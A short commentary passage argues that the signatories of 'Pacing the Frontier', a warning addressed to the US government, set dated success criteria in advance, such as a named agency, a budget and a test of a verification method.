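A warning addressed to a single recipient, as "Pacing the Frontier" is to the US government, has no comparison group. The signatories can still choose a date, say July 28, 2027, and list now what they would count as success by then, such as a named agency, a budget and a first test of a verification method. Without a list, they could count almost any speech about AI safety as a result.
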